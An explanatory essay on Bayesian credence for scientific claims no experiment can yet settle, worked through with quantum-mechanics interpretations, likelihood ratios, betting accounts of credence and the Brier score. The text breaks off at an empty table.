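# Credences, and ranges of credence, for scientific claims that experiments cannot yet decide

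## Credence, coherence and the example of quantum interpretations

A credence is a person's degree of belief that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who is 80% sure that a train will be late has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. Credences are the main subject of Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly people should believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs. Often an observation soon settles whether a claim is true, as when the train arrives. But scientists also assign credences to some claims that no current experiment can decide.

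Suppose someone asks a physicist about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own world. She answers that it has maybe a 10% chance of being true, somewhere between 3% and 30%. The 10% is a credence of 0.10. The 3% to 30% is a stated range, which is a range someone attaches to a credence without yet explaining what the range means. It is not obvious what her answer means, or how she could defend it against a colleague who says 60%.

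### What the number describes

In the first chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), Michael Titelbaum classes credences as attitudes, along with belief, disbelief and certainty. On what he reports as the usual view, the number belongs to the attitude and not to the claim. The physicist has 0.10 confidence in the claim that many-worlds is true, which is different from fully believing a second claim, "the probability of many-worlds is 10%". Titelbaum points out that children can be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability. He adds that it is hard to find one concept of probability that fits every claim people have opinions about. Many-worlds illustrates the difficulty, since nobody has a sample of universes in which to count how often it is true.

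### The measurement problem

Physicists describe a quantum system, such as an atom, by a mathematical object called a wavefunction. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (McKeever and Nazir, 2026) sets out the textbook rules for using it, including two for how it changes. While the system is left alone, the wavefunction changes smoothly and predictably, following the Schrödinger equation. It can be a superposition, a combination of several different states. When someone measures the system, one result appears at random, with a probability that physicists calculate from the wavefunction using the Born rule, and the wavefunction jumps to the state that matches the result. Physicists call this jump "collapse".

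Take a silver atom flying through an uneven magnetic field, which deflects it either up or down. If the atom starts in an equal superposition of "up" and "down", the measurement rule gives each result a probability of one half, and that is what experimenters find over many trials. But the detector is a physical object too, so the Schrödinger equation should also apply to the atom and the detector together. Leaving out the numerical factors, it gives this:

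(up + down), detector ready → (up, detector reads "up") + (down, detector reads "down")

The detector is now part of the superposition, with both readings present, yet people only ever see one. This is the measurement problem. Physicists get no single result if they apply the Schrödinger equation to everything, and although adding collapse gives them one, the textbook rules don't explain what makes an interaction a measurement or why measurements should be exempt from the equation. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated the problem in 1935 with a cat whose life depends on a random quantum event and which, according to the equation, ends up in a superposition of alive and dead.

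Decoherence is a widely used answer to part of the puzzle. A detector constantly interacts with the air and light around it, which makes the two readings stop interfering with each other in any way that people could notice. McKeever and Nazir stress that decoherence does not solve the whole puzzle, because both terms are still in the total wavefunction and nothing has yet selected one of them.

### Five accounts of what happens

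An interpretation of quantum mechanics describes what the world is like if the theory's predictions are correct. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) sorts the best-known interpretations into five broad approaches.

- The Copenhagen interpretation descends from the views of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, who held that an unmeasured particle has no definite properties. Measurement brings about a definite result at random, and its supporters offer no deeper mechanism for how this happens.
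- On epistemic approaches, the wavefunction represents information or belief and is not a picture of the physical world. Collapse is then a change in somebody's expectations, and in the version called QBism these are one particular agent's expectations about that agent's own future experiences.
- On many-worlds, the wavefunction is real and never collapses. Both terms in the silver-atom formula persist as separate worlds, with a copy of the experimenter who sees "up" in one and a copy who sees "down" in the other.
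- On the Bohmian approach, particles have definite positions at all times and a real wave guides them along definite paths. The result only looks random because nobody knows the exact starting positions, and the motion of one particle can depend instantly on particles far away.
- On spontaneous-collapse theories, a real wavefunction collapses by itself at random moments, with no need for an observer. In the best-known model this happens to a single particle about once in 300 million years, but a detector contains so many particles that it settles on one reading almost at once.

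Unlike the interpretations, spontaneous collapse changes the Schrödinger equation and so leads to slightly different predictions. Strictly speaking, it is a rival theory, although physicists usually discuss it along with the interpretations.

These disagreements concern the world, not only words. A many-worlds supporter thinks that two readings exist after the silver atom reaches the detector. A Bohmian thinks that only one exists and that the atom's starting position helped determine which one. A follower of Bohr agrees that there is only one reading but denies that anything about the atom had settled it beforehand.

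DeBrota and List (2026), in *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics*, give a more systematic map of the disagreement. They start from seven theses that look plausible before one has studied any quantum mechanics:

1. Measurement outcomes correspond to facts of some kind.
2. Facts hold outright, and not merely relative to something else.
3. The facts of any possible world fit together.
4. There is one objective world.
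5. A measurement in one place has no instantaneous effects in a distant place.
6. Experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of one another and of the state of the thing they measure.
7. There is more than one observer.

Building on John Bell's 1964 theorem, DeBrota and List show that the seven theses cannot all be true if the predictions of quantum mechanics are correct, although any six of them can be. So anyone who accepts those predictions has to reject at least one thesis, and supporters of different interpretations reject different ones. Bohmians give up the fifth. DeBrota and List think that many-worlds supporters can keep the fourth, though they might be expected to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised 2026) helps to explain why, since it describes the many worlds as parts of a single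 universe with a single quantum state.

### What coherence requires

The physicist's 0.10 for many-worlds puts limits on her other opinions. Suppose she fills in the rest of the list as follows (the figures are invented).

| Option | Credence |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 0.25 |
| Epistemic approaches | 0.20 |
| Many-worlds | 0.10 |
| Bohmian | 0.10 |
| Spontaneous collapse | 0.05 |
| None of these | 0.30 |

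The last row is the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed options is true. It matters here because the right account may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

Credences are coherent if they satisfy the laws of probability. Titelbaum gives the laws in their standard form, due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. No credence is below 0. A logical truth, such as "many-worlds is true or it is not", has a credence of 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

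The physicist's credence in many-worlds is 0.10, so her credence that it is false must be 0.90. Her six options exclude one another and leave nothing out, so her credences in them must add up to 1, as they do. If a colleague persuades her to raise her credence in many-worlds to 0.30, she must lower her credences in the other options by a total of 0.20. She also cannot be more confident of a claim than of something it entails. Both many-worlds and the Bohmian approach entail that the wavefunction is real and never collapses, so her credence in that broader claim must be at least 0.20.

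The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple example of incoherence, in which a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. These add up to 1.05, so someone who paid $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, would lose $5 either way.

In practice the trouble more often starts with the list itself. Gibney notes that some modern versions of Copenhagen are themselves epistemic, so a careless table would count the same view in two rows. When two claims overlap, one has to subtract the credence that both are true:

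credence in (A or B) = credence in A + credence in B − credence in (A and B)

The physicist can avoid the subtraction by deciding in advance which row the epistemic versions of Copenhagen belong in. Until she does, it is unclear whether her figures should add up to 1.

But credences can be coherent without being well supported. A second physicist who puts 0.98 on the Bohmian approach and divides the remaining 0.02 among the other rows is just as coherent as the first. So is a person who is nearly certain of some bizarre sceptical scenario, as Titelbaum observes. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent starting credences, while objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to favor one possibility over another.

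### How evidence moves a credence

The prior is the credence that a person has before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. In its basic form, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

credence in H given E = (credence in E given H × credence in H) ÷ credence in E

The last term is awkward. To know how probable the evidence was overall, the physicist would have to know how probable it was on every hypothesis, including those in the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* therefore recommends comparing hypotheses two at a time. If one writes the rule out for each of two rivals and divides one line by the other, the awkward term cancels, leaving the odds form:

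posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the ratio of the two credences. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true.

The physicist has a credence of 0.10 in many-worlds and 0.05 in spontaneous collapse, so her prior odds are 2 to 1 for many-worlds. Suppose a laboratory then looks for the tiny disturbances that spontaneous collapses should cause, and finds none. Suppose also that this null result was certain if many-worlds is true, and had a probability of one half if spontaneous collapse is true, because only some versions of the theory imply an effect large enough to detect. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so her posterior odds are 4 to 1.

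Her credence in many-worlds itself has hardly moved, though, because evidence against a rival with low credence raises each remaining option only slightly. If all the other options in her table also made the null result certain, spontaneous collapse falls from 0.05 to about 0.026, and the others divide what it lost in proportion to their credences. Many-worlds rises from 0.10 to about 0.103.

The same arithmetic shows how wide her stated range is. A credence of 3% corresponds to odds of 3 to 97, and 30% to odds of 3 to 7, so moving from the bottom of the range to the top would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14. Her 10% is near the middle on this scale, since a ratio a little under 4 would move her from 3% to 10%, or from 10% to 30%. Data with a likelihood ratio of 1 would not change the odds, however much of it there was.

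### What "a high credibility interval" might mean

Someone might ask whether it makes sense to have "a high credibility interval" about an interpretation of quantum mechanics. The phrase is ambiguous, and the physicist's answer helps distinguish its meanings.

It could mean a credence near 1. A person who is 95% confident that many-worlds is true finds it highly credible in the everyday sense, and the physicist plainly does not. This meaning doesn't require an interval of credences.

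It could also mean a wide stated range. The upper end of 3% to 30% is ten times the lower end, and a more hesitant colleague might say 1% to 80%. The width of a range doesn't show how confident someone is in the interpretation. "95%, give or take one point" and "10%, give or take one point" are equally narrow ranges.

Or the speaker may have a statistical term in mind. A credible interval is a range that contains an unknown quantity with a given posterior probability, such as 95%. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic*, the evidence from enough tosses of a possibly biased coin might make it 95% probable that the coin's chance of landing heads lies between 0.67 and 0.77. The "high" number here, 95%, is the probability that the interval contains that chance, not the probability that the coin will land heads. Similarly, a 95% credible interval from 0.03 to 0.30 would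 not make many-worlds probable, and the physicist would first have to name the unknown quantity that the interval is about.

A physicist might be nearly certain of many-worlds, give a wide range of credence for it, or attach a 95% credible interval to it. Each response has to be assessed separately, because a good argument that one is reasonable would not show that the other two are.

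## What it means that experiments cannot decide

No experiment has yet shown whether many-worlds is true. People often call the interpretations of quantum mechanics untestable for this reason, but the word covers several situations that affect the physicist's credence in different ways.

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they agree on the probability of every possible observation. No future instrument could help anyone choose between them. Other theories predict different results, but only for an experiment that nobody knows how to build. Still others predict different results for experiments that are already running. And some claims are too vague to give a probability to any particular result, so they cannot be compared with the data.

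These descriptions apply to pairs of claims. An experiment might distinguish Bohmian mechanics from spontaneous collapse but not from many-worlds. So the table compares each of the physicist's other options with many-worlds. It splits Copenhagen in two, because some of its supporters treat collapse as a physical event and others never say what counts as a measurement.

| Option | Where its predictions differ from those of many-worlds |
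|---|---|
| Copenhagen, with collapse as a physical event | In an experiment that reverses an observer's measurement, which nobody can build |
| Copenhagen, with "measurement" left undefined | Unclear, because it gives no definite prediction for that experiment |
| Epistemic approaches | Nowhere |
| Bohmian | Nowhere, if the particles' starting positions follow the Born rule |
| Spontaneous collapse | In experiments under way |
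| None of these | Unclear, because the catch-all makes no predictions of its own |

The condition in the Bohmian row is the equilibrium hypothesis, which Bohmians usually assume: at the start, the Born rule correctly described the spread of particle positions. Bohmian particles move so that if the rule is correct at one time, it remains correct. According to *What does it take to solve the measurement problem?* (2022), Bohmian mechanics with this hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as Copenhagen, and without it is a distinct theory. That theory could in principle fail a test, but it still has to match the Born rule in ordinary laboratory situations.

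### Testing spontaneous collapse

In theories of spontaneous collapse, each collapse gives a particle a slight random kick, and if the particle is charged, the kick makes it emit a little radiation. Ordinary matter should therefore emit very faint X-rays that the unmodified Schrödinger equation doesn't predict. In a large enough object, collapse should also spoil interference between the parts of a superposition.

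Physicists can look for the X-rays with dark-matter detectors, which contain a lot of material and have very little background radiation. In 2025 the XENONnT collaboration, which runs such a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported no sign of the extra X-rays. Its limits exclude the values originally proposed for the strength and length scale of collapse in continuous spontaneous localization, a leading model. Weaker collapse is still possible. So are versions in which the random kicks have no high-frequency part, because those would produce fewer X-rays. Gibney wrote in July 2025 that no experiment had found evidence for a modified Schrödinger equation.

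Supporters of spontaneous collapse can't keep lowering the proposed collapse rate indefinitely. In the best-known model, each particle collapses about once every 10^16 seconds, so a detector's pointer made of 10^22 particles undergoes about a million collapses a second, and one is enough to settle where the pointer is. If the rate were a million times lower, the first collapse would take about a second, and the theory would no longer explain why people always see one reading. The rate must therefore be low enough to agree with experiments but high enough to solve the measurement problem.

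### Reversing an observer's measurement

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a test of many-worlds in the 1980s. It relies on the Schrödinger equation, which allows interactions to run backwards. If a measurement is only an interaction, someone could in principle undo it, even after an observer has seen the result. With the silver atom from the previous section, the test would go like this.

1. Experimenters prepare the atom in an equal superposition of "up" and "down". If they turned the magnet on its side at this point, the atom would go right every time, because this particular superposition is also a definite state of "right".
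2. An observer in a perfectly isolated laboratory measures whether the atom is "up" or "down". Deutsch imagined an artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer, since nobody could control a human brain precisely enough.
3. The observer sends out a note that reads "I have seen one definite result", without revealing which. The note is the same for both results, so it carries no information about them.
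4. The experimenters outside reverse every interaction between the atom and the observer except the writing of the note. The observer's memory of the result disappears.
5. They turn the magnet on its side and measure whether the atom goes left or right.

If the wavefunction never collapsed, the reversal restores the original superposition and the atom always goes right. If it collapsed when the observer looked, the atom was left in either "up" or "down". The reversal can't bring back the missing half of the superposition, so the atom goes right only half the time.

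The experiment would be extremely hard to carry out, because the experimenters would have to keep track of every particle that the observer's memory had affected, and a single photon carrying the result out of the laboratory would ruin the run. The many-worlds entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar feat by an imaginary "superpower" who can make whole worlds interfere.

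Even a perfect experiment wouldn't establish many-worlds to everyone's satisfaction. A Bohmian, who also denies collapse, expects the atom to go right every time. A supporter of an epistemic approach expects the same, because the people outside the laboratory have learned nothing that would change their description of what is inside. Some followers of Bohr could agree if they hold that no measurement is complete until its result leaves the laboratory. An unbroken run of "right" would count heavily against the idea that observation causes a physical collapse, but it wouldn't help decide between many-worlds and these other views.

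### The tunnelling dispute

In July 2025 a team at the University of Twente published an experiment in *Nature* that seemed to make Bohmian mechanics testable after all. *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis 2025, since revised) explains the experiment and responds to the team's critics.

The team used photons in a thin optical cavity, where light behaves as if it were made of particles with mass. The photons travelled along a channel towards a step in potential energy. In classical physics, every particle with too little energy to climb the step would turn back. In quantum mechanics, the wavefunction continues some way past it, fading with distance, so experimenters find some photons in the classically forbidden region.

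To measure how fast those photons were going, the team placed a second channel beside the first, starting at the step. Photons passed sideways between the channels at a rate J that the team had measured independently. This acts as a clock, because a fast photon travels further along before it has had time to cross. At a short distance x past the step, the share of photons in the second channel should be about

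share = (J × x ÷ v)²

where v is the speed. For photons with enough energy to clear the step, the result matched the velocity that Bohmian mechanics assigns them. For photons with too little energy, the same method gave speeds of thousands of kilometres per second. The Bohmian velocity, which the team measured separately by interference, was consistent with zero.

One quick reply, *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet, 2025), has a four-word abstract: "No, it does not." The share of photons in each channel depends only on the wavefunction and the Born rule. Bohmians use both, so they predict the same shares as standard quantum mechanics, and therefore the same "speed" if speed is defined by those shares. Drezet and colleagues think that in the forbidden region the formula measures something other than speed.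 The wavefunction there combines two patterns that fade at different rates, and the difference between those rates determines the share.

Beck, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region*, argue that the mistake is using the sideways rate as a clock. In their analysis, that rate no longer sets the time a photon takes to cross once it is in the forbidden region, and this holds in both standard quantum mechanics and the Bohmian version. Daem, Durt and Matzkin (2025), in *Trajectories in coupled waveguides*, calculated the Bohmian paths for the whole two-dimensional arrangement and got the same results as the standard theory.

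Klaers and colleagues accept that Bohmian mechanics predicts the right density of photons. They challenge its guiding equation, which describes how the wave moves the particles. This equation doesn't follow from the Schrödinger equation, and other guiding laws would give the same densities. They ask why a method that gives the right speed above the step should stop measuring speed below it, and they object to any answer that assumes the guiding equation, since that is what they are testing. Drezet and colleagues had also pointed out that light leaks from the cavity, which gives the photons a Bohmian velocity of roughly 30 kilometres per second. Klaers and colleagues reply that this is far short of about 2,000 kilometres per second.

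The Twente team also offers an alternative guiding law for a simple step with one channel. In this model, photons enter the forbidden region at the speed that the experiment suggests, turn back at random points, and produce the usual density. The standard guiding equation already gives the right photon counts, so the counts can't favor the new law over it. Someone who prefers the new law also needs the premise that the channel method measures how fast a particle really moves. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) makes the more general point that experiments can't distinguish between a large family of Bohmian guiding laws.

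The premise has some support, since the method works where physicists can check it. But a question such as how long a particle spends in a region can have several answers in quantum mechanics, as the experimentalist Aephraim Steinberg said in Physics World's *New experiment challenges Bohmian quantum mechanics*. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the data, and the experiment gives the physicist no reason to move credence from Bohmian mechanics to many-worlds unless she accepts the extra premise.

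### Do the rivals really match?

Philosophers call a choice between serious rival theories underdetermined when the evidence can't settle it. Quantum mechanics has become their standard example. If many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics and spontaneous collapse all fit the evidence, then at least two of them fit it despite being false. That weakens the common argument that we should believe successful theories because their success would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true.

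In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022), the philosopher David Wallace denies that the rival theories make the same predictions. Physicists developed Bohmian mechanics and the best-known collapse theories for a fixed number of slow particles. But most of the evidence for quantum mechanics involves quantum field theory, which also covers light, fast particles, and particles that appear and disappear. Wallace argues that no existing Bohmian or collapse theory reproduces even one concrete prediction of quantum field theory all the way to a visible result.

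His argument begins with how these theories solve the measurement problem. Each relies on particles having definite positions, either always or after a collapse. A pointer is a large collection of particles, so its position is then definite too. Each theory therefore has to describe the atom, the measuring device and the record that people read.

Wallace says that this simple link between the particles and the pointer disappears in quantum field theory, because particles are no longer basic. The mass and charge of an electron depend on the energy at which physicists study it. They describe nuclear matter with quarks and gluons at high energies, and with protons and neutrons at lower ones. Bohmians who attach exact positions to "the particles" have to say which description they mean, and each is only approximate. Switching to fields doesn't clearly help, since the familiar classical fields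 are also approximate. Wallace knows of no solution and doubts that one exists, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

The gap affects ordinary experiments as well as particle accelerators. Wallace gives three examples.

- The sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more than red, and calculating exactly how blue it is takes a quantum theory of light.
- Atoms give off light at particular frequencies. The theory of slow particles gives the energy levels behind those frequencies, but the light itself lies outside it.
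- When electrons pass through two slits, the theory of slow particles can predict where they land. Experimenters see where they land because a screen emits a flash, and the flash is again light.

The silver-atom experiment is probably one of the few exceptions. In the original version, the atoms piled up on a sheet until people could see them, so the theory of slow particles may cover the whole experiment.

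Wallace's opponents Jean Bricmont and Dennis Dieks maintain that Bohmian field theories already exist. Wallace replies that they cite proposals without calculating any of the hard cases. He suggests they try the scattering of an electron and a positron, including the quantum corrections, and follow it through to the record of the result. Two others, Detlef Dürr and Dustin Lazarovici, object that quantum field theory is mathematically unsound, so nobody should demand that a rival reproduce it. Wallace thinks physicists dealt with this worry in the 1970s, when they learned to treat such theories as accurate over a limited range of energies.

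Craig Callender and Matthias Egg treat the dispute as a clash of values, in which Wallace prizes a theory's range and Bricmont prizes clarity and explanatory power. Wallace replies, convincingly, that clarity can decide between theories only if they fit the same data. Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's and agrees with it at low speeds, yet nobody concludes that the evidence fails to decide between them.

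Callender also describes the three approaches as unfinished research programmes. Wallace finds this more reasonable, but points out that science is full of unfinished programmes and that their existence doesn't show the evidence will never decide between them. *Do We Have Any Viable Solution to the Measurement Problem?* (2023) agrees with him that the rival single-world realist accounts have structural difficulties with quantum field theory.

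Many-worlds may not give probabilities to the data either, though. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that it can't account for the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement results. In their view, many-worlds supporters can't add the rule as a basic law, because worlds aren't basic objects in their theory and the law would have nothing to be about. They can't deduce it from the Schrödinger equation, because a conclusion about probability needs a premise about probability. And they can't infer it from past results, because almost any pattern of results occurs in some world. Many-worlds supporters dispute these claims.

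Wallace sets such problems aside for the sake of argument, and observes that the failure of many-worlds would not make its rivals any more viable. He also limits his claim to theories with different equations. An epistemic approach that keeps the ordinary equations also keeps quantum field theory, so his argument gives the physicist no reason to prefer many-worlds to such an approach.

### The quantum state of the universe

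A theorem in *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable* (Chen and Tumulka, 2024) shows that evidence can be almost powerless to decide between candidates even when their predictions differ. The theorem concerns how much anyone could learn about which wavefunction the whole universe has. It assumes that quantum mechanics is correct, and it holds on the textbook, Bohmian, collapse and many-worlds versions.

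Chen and Tumulka assume that the universe has a wavefunction, and that it began as a typical member of some huge set of possible ones. One candidate is the set of low-entropy states that many physicists use to explain why time has a direction. "Typical" means that nearly every member of the set shares the property in question. The size of the set depends on its dimension d, the number of independent states needed to build all the others by superposition. As an illustration, they use a d of 10 to the power 10^80 for the universe.

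Now take any possible result of any possible observation. Each wavefunction gives it a probability. For a single particle that can be "up" or "down", these probabilities vary a lot, and a tenth of all states give "up" a probability of at least 90%. With a great many particles, nearly all states of the whole collection give "up" for the first particle a probability close to 50%, because so many independent contributions average out. In general, for all but a fraction ε of the states,

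difference between the state's probability for the result and the average probability ≤ 1 ÷ √(ε × d)

Even if d were only 10^100 and ε were one in ten billion, the difference would be at most 10^−45.

Suppose someone begins with a prior spread evenly over all the states, and then sees the result. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each state by

the state's probability for the result ÷ the average probability of the result

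If the average is one half, this factor differs from 1 by at most 2 × 10^−45 for nearly every state, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior. This requires that the result not be too improbable, because the difference is divided by the average. If the average were about 10^−45, a difference of that size could double the factor. An observation with d equally probable results would always give a result this improbable, and so would be informative, but Chen and Tumulka note that all the computers in the world could not record which result had occurred.

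Nobody can distinguish the states, although for almost any two of them there is a measurement that would tell them apart. Choosing that measurement requires knowing at least one of the two states in advance.

The theorem doesn't concern the choice between interpretations, so the physicist can't use it to defend keeping a credence of 0.10 in many-worlds. It also doesn't protect quantum mechanics from refutation, because a result that quantum mechanics made extremely improbable would still count against it.

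### Consequences for the likelihood ratio

If two theories are empirically equivalent, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 for every possible observation. So if many-worlds and the Bohmian approach are equivalent, no data can change the physicist's 1-to-1 odds between them. Something other than a test must set those odds.

The likelihood ratio between many-worlds and a physical collapse caused by observation is also 1 on all the data so far, but only because nobody has run Deutsch's test. Each run in which the atom went right would give a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 in favor of many-worlds, and ten such runs would give 2^10, or 1,024. If the atom went left even once in a flawless experiment, that would rule out many-worlds.

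Experiments are already changing the likelihood ratio for spontaneous collapse. Suppose the physicist spreads her 0.05 over many possible strengths of collapse, and three successive experiments each exclude strengths that hold half of what remains of that credence. If her other options predicted the null results with certainty, the combined ratio is 8 to 1 against spontaneous collapse, and her credence in it falls from 0.05 to about 0.007. Supporters can still propose versions with weaker collapse, but she gives those versions only the credence she had set aside for them beforehand.

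Wallace's argument needs more care because "Bohmian mechanics" can mean two things. The existing theory of slow particles gives no probability for the color of the sky, so it fails as a complete account of the world. The broader claim that a wave guides things with definite properties might still be true in a form that nobody has found. The relevant evidence for that claim is the long failure to find such a form. Suppose the physicist thinks this failure had a probability of 0.6 if the broader claim is true and 0.95 if it is false (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6 against the Bohmian approach, which is modest evidence. Someone who thinks physicists have hardly tried would put the ratio closer to 1.

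A vague claim has no likelihood ratio until someone makes it more precise. The physicist could divide her 0.25 for Copenhagen into, say, 0.10 for versions with a physical collapse and 0.15 for versions without one, and each group would make a definite prediction for Deutsch's test. She can't do the same with the 0.30 she gave the catch-all, so any probability she gives the evidence under that hypothesis is a guess.

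## Whether a credence has meaning when no test will settle the claim

If no observation can favor many-worlds over Bohmian mechanics, a sceptic may suspect that the physicist's 10% credence has no meaning.

1. A credence is a disposition to bet at certain odds.
2. A bet needs a settlement, which determines who pays whom.
3. Nobody will ever settle whether many-worlds is true.
4. Therefore nobody has a credence in many-worlds.

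Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found the subjective theory of probability, similarly held that people can assign probabilities only to claims that someone could verify. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, traces this restriction to de Finetti's view of probabilities as instruments for coping with uncertainty. On that view, coherence matters because people with incoherent probabilities can accept bets that lose them money however things turn out. But a bet on an unverifiable claim can never be settled, so nobody loses money on it, and the difference between coherent and incoherent opinions disappears.

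*On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) formalizes this idea. Bettors pay for a ticket in advance and collect if the claim is found to be true. One example is the claim that a particular number of raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter. Nobody will ever find out whether it is true, so the ticket will never pay out, and its only coherent price is 0.

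This helps the sceptic less than it seems to, because the ticket's price doesn't measure confidence. A ticket on the opposite claim, that some other number of drops fell, will never pay either, so its price is also 0. Yet almost everyone is far more confident that some other number fell than that exactly one trillion did. The two prices also break the laws of probability, since the prices of a claim and its denial should add up to 1.

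### What could still settle it

Experiments could show that many-worlds is false, although no result would prove it true, so the premise that nobody will ever settle the matter is too broad. A clear signal of spontaneous collapse in a dark-matter detector would refute many-worlds. So would a single "left" result in a flawless run of Deutsch's test, in which experimenters reverse an observer's measurement.

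Another claim that people can settle in only one direction is that a certain computer program will eventually stop. If it stops, anyone can see that it has, but if it runs forever, people may never be able to confirm this. Flaminio and colleagues discuss this example and leave the price of a bet on such a claim undefined. De Finetti thought that verifiability came in degrees, and Berkovitz reads him as allowing highly idealized kinds of verification, which might include a test that nobody can build. The sceptic's argument is therefore most threatening to credences about the choice between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, which even an ideal experiment could not settle.

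### Bets as measurements of confidence

Berkovitz thinks that de Finetti used bets to measure credences, and that many people misread him as defining a credence by the bets someone would accept. De Finetti worried that people facing a shrewd bookmaker would misstate their probabilities, and that the value of money to a person doesn't rise in step with the amount. Those worries make sense only if the person already has an opinion, which the bet may reveal well or badly. A person could then have a credence in a claim that no test will settle, just as a car battery has a voltage even if nobody can reach it with a voltmeter.

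Offering someone a bet can also change the opinion it is supposed to reveal. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue for this reason that degrees of belief are not betting rates. Suppose a nervous speaker is 90% confident that she will stay calm during a talk. If she had to bet a month's salary on it, she would be much less confident, so the odds she would accept don't match the credence she had before the offer. Betting can't affect whether many-worlds is true, but an offer might still change the physicist's mind, because she might wonder what the person offering the bet knows.

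If a credence is not a betting rate, the number needs some other meaning. One option is to compare the claim with a lottery whose odds are known, such as drawing one ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, some of them red. If only one ball is red, the physicist is more confident that many-worlds is true than that the drawn ball will be red, and if 50 are red, she is less confident of many-worlds. If her answer changes at about ten red balls, her credence in many-worlds is about 0.10.

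The physicist should compare how confident she is in each claim, not which bet she would rather take. If someone offered her $100 either for drawing a red ball or for many-worlds being true, she should choose the red ball even if the urn held only one, because nobody would ever pay her for many-worlds. The sceptic may object that her answer can't then be checked. That is largely true, but people take one another's word for many other opinions that never lead to a bet. She may hesitate when the urn holds between five and 20 red balls, but she still has an opinion, because she doesn't hesitate at one or at 50.

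Some philosophers instead take her 10% to be a belief about how strongly the evidence supports many-worlds, a reading that doesn't depend on a bet either.

### Uncertainty without a settlement

The statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show that people can be uncertain about something that is no longer random. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, he tosses the coin, peeks at it and covers it up, then asks people for "your" probability of heads. Most hesitate and then repeat "50–50", although the coin has already landed.

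If instead nobody looks at the coin and it falls into a furnace, the result is lost for good. It would still be odd to say that everyone's 50–50 lost its meaning when the coin melted, since neither their state of mind nor the thing they were uncertain about had changed. The sceptic can reply that people have watched many coins land, whereas nobody has watched a series of universes. That difference is real, but it affects how well someone can support the number, and a poorly supported number can still have a meaning.

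One can also keep the betting account by imagining that an oracle who knows the right answer will announce it tomorrow. The physicist's 10% then means that she would pay up to $10 for a ticket that returns $100 if the oracle names many-worlds. In the framework of Flaminio and colleagues, imagining the oracle amounts to assuming that people could come to learn anything consistent with what they know now. Under that assumption, every claim could be settled, and the ordinary laws of probability apply to every bet.

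But the oracle might also change her opinion. If the physicist had doubted that there was a right answer, the oracle's existence would show her that there was one. So she has to ask how she would bet on her present opinions, before learning anything from the oracle's existence. The imaginary bet then measures a credence she already has.

Some choices depend on whether a claim is true, even though nobody will ever find out. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. The staff can open a slip of paper that someone has already drawn from a hat, or they can pay $50 to use a quantum random-number generator. Both methods are fair. But if many-worlds is true, the slip names the same patient in all the worlds, while the generator produces both results, so each patient gets the drug in some worlds.

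Suppose the physicist is in charge and thinks it would be worth $400 for each patient to get the drug somewhere. With a credence of 0.10 in many-worlds, the generator is worth 0.10 × $400 = $40 to her, which is less than it costs. At 0.30, it would be worth $120 and she should use it. She will never learn whether she chose well, but her credence still affects what she should do. This is a problem for de Finetti's view that probabilities for unverifiable claims have no use. He could reply that a probability is useful only if experience can show whether it served someone well, but people often care about consequences they will never see, for example when they write a will.

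### Accuracy and the Brier score

Many philosophers now think that a credence should be accurate, meaning high if the claim is true and low if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011, revised 2023) distinguishes arguments based on this purely epistemic value from arguments about bets. This value depends on whether the claim is true, so a credence can be accurate or inaccurate even if nobody ever finds out.

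The best-known measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to judge weather forecasts. For a single claim,

penalty = (credence − truth value)²

where the truth value is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower penalty is better. The physicist's credence of 0.10 gets a penalty of 0.81 if many-worlds is true and 0.01 if it is false. She can't know which penalty she has, but she can work out what to expect, given her own credence:

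expected penalty = 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.09

Suppose she considers reporting 0.5 instead, perhaps because it sounds more modest when nobody knows the answer. The table shows what she should expect from four possible reports if her actual credence is 0.10.

| Report | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
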